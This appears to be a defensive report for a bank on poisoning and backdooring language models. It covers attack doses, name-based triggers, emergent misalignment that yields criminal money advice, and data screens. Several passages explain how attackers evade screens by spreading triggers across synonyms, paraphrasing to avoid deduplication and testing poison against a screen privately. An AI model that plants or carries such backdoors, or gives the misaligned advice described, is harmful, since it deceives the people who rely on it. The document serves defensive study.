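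Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger corpora offer more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant. This argument is convincing for web crawls, but it applies less well to a bank that enlarges its corpus with old regulatory filings, since outsiders cannot easily plant text in those.

The largest model in their pretraining tests had 13 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and a search in October 2026 found no pretraining test on a larger one. They planted only simple behaviours in pretraining. The rule also doesn't hold in every setting. *Phantom Transfer*, a study of models trained on another model's output, found that the share of poisoned data mattered.

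### Harder behaviour, more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complicated backdoor in models that operate a computer. The trigger was meant to make the models run a command the attacker chose. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, with poison only in the pretraining text.

In the largest model, with an unusual string of characters as the trigger, 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the tokens) produced a success rate of 20.0%. The rate was only 1.4% with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably made Souly's models produce gibberish. Even the 1.4% comes from a lenient test, because the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them worked. Each of these low-dose results comes from a single training run, and 50,000 documents did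 slightly worse than 2,500.

The choice of trigger mattered more. When the trigger was a company's name inside an ordinary file location, the 0.1% dose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, and it worked just as well on locations that weren't in the poison. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Norvale's name could also serve as a trigger, but running a fixed command is a different task from giving a favourable opinion, so the 92.7% rate can't be applied directly to that case.

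The share of bad text does seem useful for estimating a different kind of harm, the general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger part of the training text than attack studies usually do and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

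where *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants that they fitted to the results. Both changed with the model's size and with how long it had trained. This equation describes damage that a bank would notice in an ordinary accuracy test. It gives no estimate of how many documents a hidden backdoor needs.

### What later clean training removes

Poison in the bank's 50 million documents would reach the model before fine-tuning, so the clean examples used in fine-tuning might remove its effect. Results differ across the experiments on how often this happens.

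Later clean training weakens some attacks more than others. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. In the Pythia model, further clean pretraining weakened the language switch only slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spaced out the poison. The preference for one company mostly faded in the larger models of the 2026 experiment. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and Hu and colleagues measured their 92.7% rate after three stages of clean training.

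Training aimed at the planted behaviour works much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers were enough to cut the language switch sharply, and with at least 100, the switch succeeded less than 30% of the time. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a bank that suspects poison without knowing its purpose cannot write such examples.

Fine-tuning on the bank's 20,000 examples may therefore remove some planted behaviour, but the bank has no good reason to rely on this. The fine-tuning set can also contain poison, and the Llama equation gives the amount needed there as about 33 examples, or 0.16% of the set.

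### False statements in medicine

Medicine is the nearest comparison with finance, since both fields use specialised vocabulary and wrong answers can be harmful. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in The Pile, which was also part of BloombergGPT's training data (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025).

According to NYU Langone, the lead author's hospital, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The poison consisted of false medical claims, so the result is more relevant to finance than an attack that produces gibberish. But false claims about companies might not work at the same dose, because medical facts are fairly stable, whereas a company's results change every quarter and the training data contains many conflicting reports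 about them.

The study's supplementary material also counts how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. Some companies are probably mentioned much more often than others, too. If only 1,000 of the bank's 50 million documents mention Norvale, 250 false ones would make up a fifth of the training documents that mention it. For a large company mentioned in 500,000 documents, they would make up 0.05%. The smaller company would probably be easier to misrepresent, but none of these studies tested that directly. The number of false documents and their share of the whole corpus are the same in both cases, so neither measure reflects the difference.

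### The numbers for the bank

In the bank's corpus, 250 documents are 0.0005%. A 0.001% share is 500 documents and a 0.1% share is 50,000. The table shows what each assumption implies if the bank makes its corpus ten times smaller or larger.

| Assumption | 5 million documents | 50 million documents | 500 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents are enough | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.001% is enough | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
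| 0.1% is enough | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

At the bank's current corpus size, the first two rows are close. They are even closer in tokens, because Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the bank's average 1,000, so 250 poisoned documents come to 0.00084% of the bank's 50 billion tokens. For a simple backdoor, then, the bank faces a similar threat under either assumption, and the dispute matters mainly if the bank plans to change the size of its corpus. Buying 450 million more clean documents would force the attacker to plant ten times as much poison under the 0.001% assumption, but it wouldn't help under the fixed-number assumption.

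The gap between 500 and 50,000 matters more, because it changes which attackers the bank should worry about. If Norvale issues 25 misleading press releases a year, it will have 250 in the corpus after ten years, which is enough only in the first row. An attacker might control 5,000 documents through expired domains, which would be enough in the first two rows but is only a tenth of what the third requires. An attacker who needed 50,000 would probably have to control a whole data supplier or run an operation on the scale of the Pravda network.

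These figures count documents that reach the training run, and an outsider usually has to plant more. The 2026 paper on propaganda estimates that an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen crawled page has a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the final corpus. Most pages do not take comments, and filters remove most of the rest. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated posting. A supplier whose feed goes straight into the corpus avoids these losses.

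The bank should not treat any of these figures as a safe limit. The 100 documents that failed contained random tokens and targeted one behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A more skilled attacker, a larger model or a higher learning rate could reduce the number needed, and an attack on a rarely mentioned company might need less text than a general backdoor. A more complicated behaviour could need far more than 250 documents. Researchers also choose their own thresholds for success, and a shift too small to count in an experiment could still affect trades if the bank used the model on thousands of headlines.

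The bank can partly estimate how much poison would be enough by planting harmless backdoors at different doses and checking which ones survive training, as Zhang and colleagues suggest developers do. It could add 25, 250 and 2,500 documents that teach a test model to answer a meaningless phrase with a fixed word, then fine-tune the model as usual. If the fixed word still appears at 250, an attacker could plant a similar behaviour with 250 documents or fewer. If it appears only at 2,500, a determined attacker may still succeed with fewer documents by designing more effective poison than the bank's.

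## Check fine-tuning data for triggers, false labels and bad advice

The bank has good reason to read all 20,000 of its fine-tuning examples, because one bad example can do more harm than one bad document in the larger corpus. This is partly because each example makes up a much larger share of its dataset, but more because of how fine-tuning works.

Training software processes examples in batches, and after each batch it adjusts the model's parameters by roughly the average of the changes computed for each example. A fine-tuning batch can be as small as four examples, so one bad example may account for a quarter of an adjustment. Batches held about 1,000 examples when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia. The software also tends to go through a small dataset several times, whereas it processes most pretraining text only once or a few times.

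A false statement in a pretraining document may affect only a few of the hundreds of tokens the model learns to predict. A sentiment example used for fine-tuning usually has a single label as its answer, so if the label is false, nearly everything the model learns from that example is wrong. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training on clean data will weaken what the model learned from it.

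The Llama equation gives about 33 poisoned examples for this dataset. An annotator who labels one headline a minute could produce that many in just over half an hour.

### Ordinary names as triggers

A trigger can look like ordinary text. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, used names such as "James Bond" and "Martin King". They fine-tuned three open-weight models of two to three billion parameters on ten tasks, each with about 500 examples, making ten passes through the data. For each trigger, they inserted the name into 150 examples, 3% of the total, and changed their labels to a chosen target. The poisoned examples came from general sentiment and toxicity tasks, none of them financial.

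When a test input contained a planted name, the models gave the attacker's label 88–99% of the time. With "Tom Jerry", a name the researchers had not planted, they gave that label about 20% of the time, which is their ordinary error rate. The tests used classification tasks that were not in the training data, so the backdoors carried over between tasks. A bank that fine-tunes one model for several jobs should therefore check all the datasets equally carefully, including those for minor jobs.

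The researchers also planted three names in the same model. Each worked about as well as it did alone, within two percentage points. If the bank finds one backdoor, it can't assume there are no others.

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In a Llama model trained with only the trigger "James Bond", "James" alone activated the backdoor 43% of the time and "Bond" alone 41%. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues also planted similar names, such as "Jim Bar", the rate for "James" rose to 71%. This makes testing slightly easier, because a tester who tries a name close to the trigger will see far more errors than usual. A backdoor aimed at one company could also distort the scores of companies with similar names, though nobody has tested this with company names.

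*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It poisoned four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with five arrangements of triggers and tested them on short film reviews. The models gave the attacker's chosen label in 87.5–100% of cases with the trigger and 48–63% without it. The rate without the trigger is probably no cause for concern, because the reviews have only two possible labels and an accurate model would give the attacker's label to about half of them anyway. Unpoisoned models did so in 51–59% of cases.

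The five success rates for Llama 2 7B, one of the four models, also appear in a table about a different task, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error. Excluding that model gives a range of 91–100% and doesn't change the conclusion.

The benchmark also measured whether a trigger could change the tone of text a model writes, rather than a label it chooses. Success rates ranged from 5% to 92%. The made-up word "BadMagic" worked on 65–92% of inputs, but "Current year: 2024" never worked on more than 14%. A model that returns one of three sentiment labels is probably an easier target than one that writes summaries, so the bank should start with the sentiment data.

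### Reading the labels

In both studies, the text plainly contradicts its false label, so a careful person who read every example would catch most of the poisoned ones. Checking only a random sample works much less well, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 of the bank's 20,000 examples, or 5%, and 33 of the 20,000 are poisoned. Each poisoned example has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the reviewer sees none of them is

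0.95^33 ≈ 0.18

On average, the sample will contain one or two poisoned examples. If the annotators also mislabel 5% of headlines by accident, it will contain about 50 ordinary mistakes. The reviewer would record all of them as an acceptable error rate and not investigate further.

A reviewer can learn more from the same amount of reading if the examples are grouped by company. If 60 examples mention Norvale and 33 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads the 60 together will find that more than half have the wrong label and that every mistake favours the company. The bank can also group the examples by annotator. An honest annotator who misunderstood the instructions will make the same kind of mistake about many companies, while a bribed annotator has a reason to make it about only one.

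Two people should independently label at least part of each group. Sentiment is partly a matter of opinion, so the bank needs to know how often honest annotators disagree before it treats a disagreement as suspicious.

Checking that labels are correct does not catch the "clean-label" poisoning described by Sivapiromrat and colleagues, in which the attacker inserts malicious examples with correct labels. If a phrase appears only in headlines that really are positive, the model may learn to treat the phrase as a positive sign. The reviewer therefore also needs to look for names and phrases that nearly always come with the same label. Many of these will not come from an attack, since a company that had an excellent year will mostly have positive headlines.

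### Backdoors in transaction records

One backdoor experiment used bank data, but in the form of card transaction sequences rather than text. Kovtun, Ermilova and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, trained models on merchant category codes, which classify the business where a customer spent money. The models used the sequence of a customer's purchases to predict whether the customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married. The researchers trained these small networks from scratch, so the results are weak evidence of how much poisoned data it would take to backdoor a language model.

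In the simpler attacks, the researchers added rare codes or an unusual pair of codes to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reversed the labels. The poisoned models were mostly about as accurate on clean data as clean models. But the clean models were only 55–64% accurate, and guessing would give 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall. Some attacks failed, depending on the dataset and the type of network.

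The most effective attack required control of the model itself. Kovtun and colleagues built a model with one output for clean sequences, another for poisoned ones and a detector that chose between them. The poisoned output gave the wrong label for 95–99.9% of sequences containing the planted codes. Another attack changed only the numbers that represented two rare codes inside the model. The altered model was exactly as accurate as the original on ordinary customers. This backdoor worked 82–86% of the time in the largest dataset, but often did little better than chance in the two smaller ones.

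This mainly concerns banks that buy a finished model. Such a bank could compare the model with a trusted version on thousands of ordinary customers and find almost no difference, because almost none of those customers would have the planted codes. Text models have the same weakness, which can be shown without a specially built model.

### Why overall accuracy misses a backdoor

Suppose the bank's sentiment model scores 8,800 of 10,000 test headlines correctly. A backdoor then makes it score ten negative headlines about Norvale as positive, when it used to score all ten correctly. Its accuracy falls from 88.0% to 87.9%.

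A drop of that size wouldn't prompt an investigation, because accuracy would typically move by about √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, by chance if the bank drew a different set of 10,000 headlines. The next table adds invented group sizes to show how the same ten errors look in smaller parts of the test set.

| Headlines tested | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy |
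|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 8,800 | 8,790 | 88.0% → 87.9% |
| All negative | 2,500 | 2,200 | 2,190 | 88.0% → 87.6% |
| Norvale's sector | 400 | 352 | 342 | 88.0% → 85.5% |
| Norvale | 25 | 22 | 12 | 88.0% → 48.0% |
| Negative, about Norvale | 12 | 10 | 0 | 83.3% → 0% |

The bank should therefore report accuracy overall and by company, sector and label, and for each combination of company and label with enough headlines. The breakdown by label should also show the direction of the errors. Ten negative headlines scored as positive are more suspicious than five errors in each direction, because somebody could profit from errors that all go the same way.

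Small groups of headlines cause false alarms. Kirtac's dataset covered 3,452 tradable companies, so 10,000 headlines spread evenly would give each about three. A clean model that errs 12% of the time has a 0.17% chance of getting all three wrong, if its errors are independent, and that would happen to about six of the 3,452 companies. A clean model would be extremely unlikely to get twelve out of twelve wrong, but few companies will have twelve negative headlines in the test set.

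The bank can make more test cases by inserting each company's name into the same 200 negative headlines, then comparing how many the model scores as positive for each company. For 3,452 companies this comes to 690,400 headlines, which a small model can score quickly. If Norvale's count is far above the others, the bank has reason to investigate. A smaller gap might not come from poisoning, because a model may have learned that bad news matters more for some companies than for others.

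All of these tests depend on correct labels. Developers often split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part. If a dishonest annotator labelled the whole dataset, the test part will contain the same false labels, and the poisoned model's answers will be marked correct when they match them. In the example, its measured accuracy might even rise. People who had no part in preparing the training data should label the test headlines.

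Breaking down test results by company reveals a backdoor only if the test headlines contain its trigger. They will contain company names, but probably not an odd phrase that the attacker invented, so the bank also needs automated screening.

### Bad advice that spreads beyond its subject

Banks also fine-tune models to answer customers' questions. Each training example is a question with a written answer, and in a bad example the answer gives poor advice. Training on poor investment advice can teach a model to give such advice, and sometimes it also makes the model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples.

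Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested for it with advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each of eight subjects, including personal finance, health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

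The researchers tested for misalignment with 44 prompts, few of them related to the training subject. For example, they asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it was merely mistaken. All the wrong-advice datasets, including personal finance, caused a similar degree of misalignment, and the correct-advice datasets did not cause it.

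Training on bad advice in another field can also affect a model's financial advice. When someone asked the model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A bank that carefully checks its financial examples but uses a general-purpose dataset without reading it could still get a model that gives criminal advice about money.

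Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. They are also harder for reviewers to catch, because they contained technical detail and looked plausible, while the obvious errors were often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious and sarcastic ones who give bad advice on purpose. When it is fine-tuned on bad advice, imitating such a person makes the training answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. The model then imitates that kind of person on other subjects too.

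They tested this by splitting GPT-4o's internal activity into millions of patterns called features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary copy of GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the damaged copies reduced their misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, although several other features also contribute.

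In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used an undamaged model to find a pattern of internal activity that separates honest answers from dishonest ones. They then used that pattern to restore honesty in an emergently misaligned model. A bank could try this only with a model whose internal activity it can change, which rules out most models it rents.

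A model can also become misaligned through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice, and the model became misaligned. The grader's instructions therefore need the same review as the training examples.

### Mixing in ordinary conversation

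Turner and colleagues (2025) released several datasets of narrowly harmful advice, including one on risky financial decisions. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team found models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. These figures are not specific to the financial dataset.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained two other open-weight models on equal parts Turner's risky financial advice and ordinary chat. They then asked each model ten general questions. Gemma-2-9B gave almost no misaligned answers, but Qwen3-8B gave them 18% of the time (±8 percentage points). Neither model showed much misalignment when the researchers replaced the financial advice with bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports.

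Karvonen and colleagues conclude that mixing in chat data suppressed the effect. They are probably right, because the datasets readily caused problems in other models when used without it. But the rates they report are for mixed training, so they don't show how large the effect would have been in these models without the chat data. The financial dataset was the one clear exception, so a bank should be cautious about relying on added chat data.

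A lower rate on general questions also does not mean that the financial advice has improved, because half of the training examples still taught the models to recommend excessive risk. Mixing chat examples into the training data may leave a bank with a model that passes a general safety test but still tells customers to borrow money for speculative shares, so the bank needs to test the model's financial advice as well.

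Repairing the model afterwards raises the same problem, because retraining on good data can correct its general behaviour without fully removing the original fault. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then fine-tuned it further on correct examples. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code, or of correct health advice, reduced misalignment on their main test to 0.5% or less. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Similarly, retraining a bank's model on good general conversation might correct its broader misbehaviour but leave it giving bad investment advice.

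### How much wrong advice a model tolerates

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from finance, health, law or coding, with 10% to 90% of the examples wrong. For every subject except coding, they tested obvious and subtle errors separately. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 questions on the subject.

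The paper contradicts itself about the range that matters most to a bank. Its abstract states that 10–25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance, its results section calls the effects of the same amount insignificant, and its discussion claims a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers. The appendix tables give the actual counts. For finance, they work out as follows:

| Wrong examples | Obvious errors: excellent answers | Obvious errors: poor or dangerous | Subtle errors: excellent answers | Subtle errors: poor or dangerous |
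|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 25% | 14% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 50% | 17% | 10% | 27% | 0% |
| 75% | 6% | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| 90% | 2% | 85% | 8% | 67% |

At 10% and 25%, the grader found no poor or dangerous answers, which contradicts the discussion section. Excellent answers were much rarer than with the original GPT-4o, which gave them 92% of the time. The abstract seems to refer to this drop.

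Wrong data may not have caused that drop. When the errors were obvious, the share of excellent answers barely changed as wrong examples rose from 10% to 50%. If the errors had caused the drop, more of them should have made it worse. The paper also treats the original GPT-4o as the case with 100% correct examples, although that model had no fine-tuning on this data. The correct training answers may have been shorter or plainer than what GPT-4o normally writes, so fine-tuning on them could have lowered the score too. Testing this requires a copy fine-tuned on 6,000 correct examples, which a bank that repeats the experiment should include.

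The zeros don't rule out dangerous advice, because the rows for subtle errors cover only about 50 answers each and the rows for obvious errors about 100. If a grader finds no dangerous answers in 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 50 answers it could be as high as 6%. At 3%, a bank that answers 10,000 customer questions a month would give dangerous advice about 300 times a month.

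Ouyang and colleagues also tested the finance models on questions unrelated to finance. They found no harmful answers until 75% of the training examples were wrong. At that level, 9.5% of answers were harmful when the errors were obvious and 5.0% when they were subtle. At 90%, the rates rose to 22.5% and 38.9%. The harmful answers included advice to pour water on burning oil and to wear ordinary sneakers while repairing the roof of a three-storey house.

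OpenAI's own mixing tests, also with 6,000 examples, found a lower threshold for health advice, where misalignment appeared when 25% of the advice was subtly wrong. For code, it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The tests did not cover personal finance. The two papers used different questions and graders, and their health results can't be compared directly because the appendix by Ouyang and colleagues repeats the finance figures where the health figures should be. The bank can't assume that either threshold applies to its own model.

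There is also some evidence that models change below these thresholds. In OpenAI's tests, the feature associated with dubious characters became noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. In the bank's dataset, 5% would be 1,000 examples.

Ouyang and colleagues advise firms to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning. This is sensible for a general question-answering service if the original model already does well. It doesn't help a bank that needs the model to follow the bank's own labelling scheme or product rules, because only the bank's examples contain them.

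The bank's advice data needs reviewers who have professional knowledge of the subject and who check the reasons given as well as the recommendation. In the paper, a model trained mostly on obvious errors told a student to put all his money into high-risk stocks and rely on credit cards in an emergency. Almost anybody would reject that answer. A model trained mostly on subtle errors said municipal bonds were essentially risk-free because the US government backed them. Cities and states issue these bonds, and the US government doesn't generally guarantee them, but a reviewer who knows little about bonds could easily accept the answer.

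### Sabotage and carelessness

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately chose or requested the bad examples, but the same examples from a careless contractor would have had the same effect. Wang and colleagues note that a firm may clean its data badly, or that an attacker may supply wrong but innocent-looking answers that get past filters for malicious text.

The number of bad examples needed can differ greatly, however. In Ouyang's tests, the grader found no dangerous advice after training with 600 wrong finance answers among 6,000. Sivapiromrat and colleagues needed only 150 poisoned examples among about 5,000 to control a label. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. A plausible reason for the gap is that correct examples on the same subject contradict scattered errors, while poisoned examples all teach one response to one trigger, and no clean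 example contradicts them if the trigger appears nowhere else in the data.

Careless errors can be just as consistent. Suppose a writer copies an outdated tax rule into 200 answers, or a sales team supplies 200 answers that describe one of the bank's own funds as safe. Either way, the model will be trained repeatedly on the same false claim, with nothing to contradict it. The fund's name would then work much like a trigger, even though nobody intended an attack. The bank should therefore give more weight to repetition than to suspected motive when it decides which errors to correct first.

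Motive still matters for the investigation, which can start from the provenance record. If the false answers come from several writers who used the same outdated manual, replacing the manual will probably solve the problem. If they come from one account, favour one issuer and were added after the final review, the bank should secure the access logs and check the account holder's other work before asking for an explanation.

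Fine-tuning can misalign a model even when the data contains no bad advice. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, and after five to ten training steps it became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned. Before accusing anyone of writing bad advice, the bank should train another copy of the original model with the same settings on examples it has fully checked. If that copy also misbehaves, the training settings are a more likely cause than bad advice in the first dataset.

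## Screen the data and test the trained model

Only software can screen the bank's 50 million documents, and no software can detect poison directly. A screen measures a property of the text, such as how unusual its wording is, and works only if poisoned text differs from clean text in that property. An attacker who knows which property the bank measures will try to make the poisoned text resemble clean text in that respect.

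How easy a backdoor is to detect depends on its trigger. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, rate triggers based on syntax, meaning or style as stealthier than inserted words such as "cf".

### What the common screens assume

Duplicate removal works against poisoning only when the attacker publishes much the same text many times. It finds exact copies by their hashes and near-copies by the long runs of words they share. It would remove the extra copies of a Norvale press release that appeared on 40 websites, whether or not the release was honest. It would have done little against the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study, because the poisoned documents had little in common except the trigger. An attacker can also avoid repeating text by having a language model rewrite one false story 250 times.

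Unusual-text scores can only detect poison that reads strangely. A trusted model computes the perplexity of each document, and the bank removes the documents with the highest values. This should catch random tokens, but it is unlikely to catch a fluent false story and will probably flag many legitimate financial documents that consist mostly of tables and ticker symbols.

Another approach converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The bank then looks for documents whose embeddings are far from all the others, or for tight clusters that nobody can explain. This assumes that poisoned text differs from clean text in subject or style. A false report of Norvale's profits would have an embedding close to those of true reports about other companies' profits, while genuine coverage of an unprecedented event might look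 like an outlier.

### Words that go with one label

Software can also search labelled data for words that appear too often with one label. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, gave each word this score:

score = log (the word's share of all words in positive examples ÷ its share in the other examples)

They tested it on film reviews, using a model of only 80 million parameters. They added the trigger word "Seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews and left the labels correct. The trigger got the highest score of any word, 2.71, but the next word got 2.34. If these are natural logarithms, the trigger was about 15 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. Words of praise are also more common in positive reviews, so a gap that small is weak evidence of poisoning.

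The second step of the method is more convincing. The researchers inserted each high-scoring word into the negative reviews and counted how many the model then labelled positive. With "seriously" inserted, the model labelled 91% of them positive, compared with 0.1% for a model fine-tuned without poison.

False labels are harder to find this way because the attacker needs fewer of them. Twenty reviews with a trigger phrase and reversed labels, 0.2% of the data, gave a 100% attack success rate. To find such triggers, Raghuram and colleagues had to accept lower scores, which meant testing more candidate words. An attacker could also make triggers harder to find by spreading the poison over several synonyms, which would keep each word's count low. A model trained on "Give your honest opinion" responded to "truthful" in 93–100% of cases.

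Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, measure a word's influence instead of its frequency. They train a temporary model on a subset of the data with equal numbers of each label, then delete one word at a time:

influence = the model's score for the label with the word − its score without the word

They average this over all examples that have that label and contain the word, then delete the examples containing the most influential words. They train the real model on the remaining data. The procedure adds 19–32% to training time.

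The table shows attack success rates for DistilBERT, a small model, with no screen, with SCOUT, and with ONION, an older screen that looks for words whose removal makes a text read more naturally. The medical triggers are the most like a company name because they fit the surrounding text. "TikTalk" is an invented app that appears in texts about mental health, and "fever" is an ordinary word in a list of symptoms.

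| Trigger | No screen | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, film reviews | 96% | 30% | 15% |
| Sentence structure, film reviews | 99% | 72% | 56% |
| Biblical style, film reviews | 98% | 70% | 42% |
| "TikTalk", mental health | 100% | 67% | 44% |
| "fever", diagnosis | 94% | 73% | 31% |

SCOUT helps, but a backdoor that works 31–44% of the time is a serious problem for a bank. Afane and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that SCOUT consistently beats the other screens. With rare words and a different model, ONION cut the success rate to 4.6% and SCOUT to 7.6%. The "fever" row may contain a misprint, because that model's accuracy jumped from 79% to 94% after screening, while two other models lost one or two points.

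Poison made up 5–10% of the data in these tests. The bank might face 33 poisoned examples in 20,000 (0.16%), and SCOUT ignores words that appear too rarely to give a reliable average. SCOUT also always removes the top few percent of words, even from a clean dataset. In financial headlines, those words would probably include "beats" and "upgrade", so the bank should read the flagged examples before it deletes them.

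### Asking another model to read the data

Of these screens, only a language model has much chance of catching bad financial advice, because it can read for meaning. But it needs careful instructions. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether models could predict from a dataset what fine-tuning on it would do. Each question combined a model, a dataset and a type of fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one test item, a user suggests putting all his savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic answer praises his instinct.

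When the researchers simply showed leading models 100 training examples and asked for a forecast, the results were close to guessing. With half the cases bad and half fine, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. The researchers then built a forecaster from four numbers:

- how often that fault had appeared after other fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushed towards the fault, according to a model that searched the dataset
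- how strongly the data pushed towards any fault at all
- how often the target model already showed the fault

A simple statistical formula combined them to estimate the probability that the fault would get worse. Given one case in which it got worse and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the worsening case the higher probability about 80% of the time. Its accuracy on the evenly balanced cases was 69.7%.

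That is useful for deciding which datasets to inspect first, but too weak for approving one. In the original test set, the fault got worse in about 22% of cases. If the forecaster had the same error rate on those cases as on the rest, it would raise 39 warnings per 100 cases, 15 of them correct, and miss seven cases where the fault got worse. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, a twentieth as many as the bank's.

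Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose individual examples to delete. They tested this on 1,000 real chat examples that had passed OpenAI's filter. On a multiple-choice test, the method left less misalignment than a plain model-based filter in three of four models and tied in the fourth. Results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random, and in simulated conversations the benefit was within the margin of error. So it isn't yet clear that the method deletes the right examples.

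### Why most flagged documents are clean

Suppose that a screen catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that 250 of the bank's 50 million documents are poisoned. Then

poisoned documents removed = 250 × 0.90 = 225

clean documents removed ≈ 50,000,000 × 0.05 = 2.5 million

share of removed documents that are poisoned ≈ 225 ÷ 2,500,225 ≈ 0.009%

Only about one in 11,000 flagged documents is poisoned, because clean documents are far more common. One employee reading a document a minute would need about 20 years to check all the flagged documents, and would probably stop paying attention long before finding the first poisoned one.

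The bank could still delete all 2.5 million flagged documents without reading them. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. Losing 5% of the clean text may hardly matter if the losses are spread evenly. But if the screen mostly flags companies with unusual names or badly formatted filings, there will be less clean text to counteract any remaining poison about those companies. The bank should count deletions by company and source before it accepts them.

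An attacker can also plant more:

| Poisoned documents planted | Removed | Left | Poisoned share of removed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 225 | 25 | 0.009% |
| 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 | 0.09% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

If the screen catches a share *c* of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant *T* ÷ (1 − *c*) documents to leave *T* in the corpus. A 90% screen therefore means planting ten times as many documents as with no screen, which could stop someone who relies on press releases but not someone who controls a data supplier. If the attacker writes poison that the same screen catches only 30% of the time, 175 of 250 planted documents will remain. An attacker who can run the screen privately will probably use it to write such poison before planting anything.

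Reviewing only the documents that two different screens both flag makes the workload manageable. If each screen has the same error rates and their errors are independent, both will flag about 200 of the 250 poisoned documents and 125,000 clean ones. Reading them all would take one person about a year. But the errors probably aren't fully independent, because fluent text about a real company would probably get past both screens.

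The numbers are much better for fine-tuning data. With 33 poisoned examples among 20,000, the screen flags about 30 of them along with roughly 1,000 clean ones. A reviewer can read all the flagged examples, around 3% of which are poisoned, in two or three days. The bank plans to read the whole set anyway, so the screen is mainly useful for deciding which examples get a second reader.

### Compare the model with one the bank trusts

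Poisoned data that gets through the screens may affect the trained model's behavior, but an ordinary benchmark probably won't detect this because its questions don't contain the trigger.

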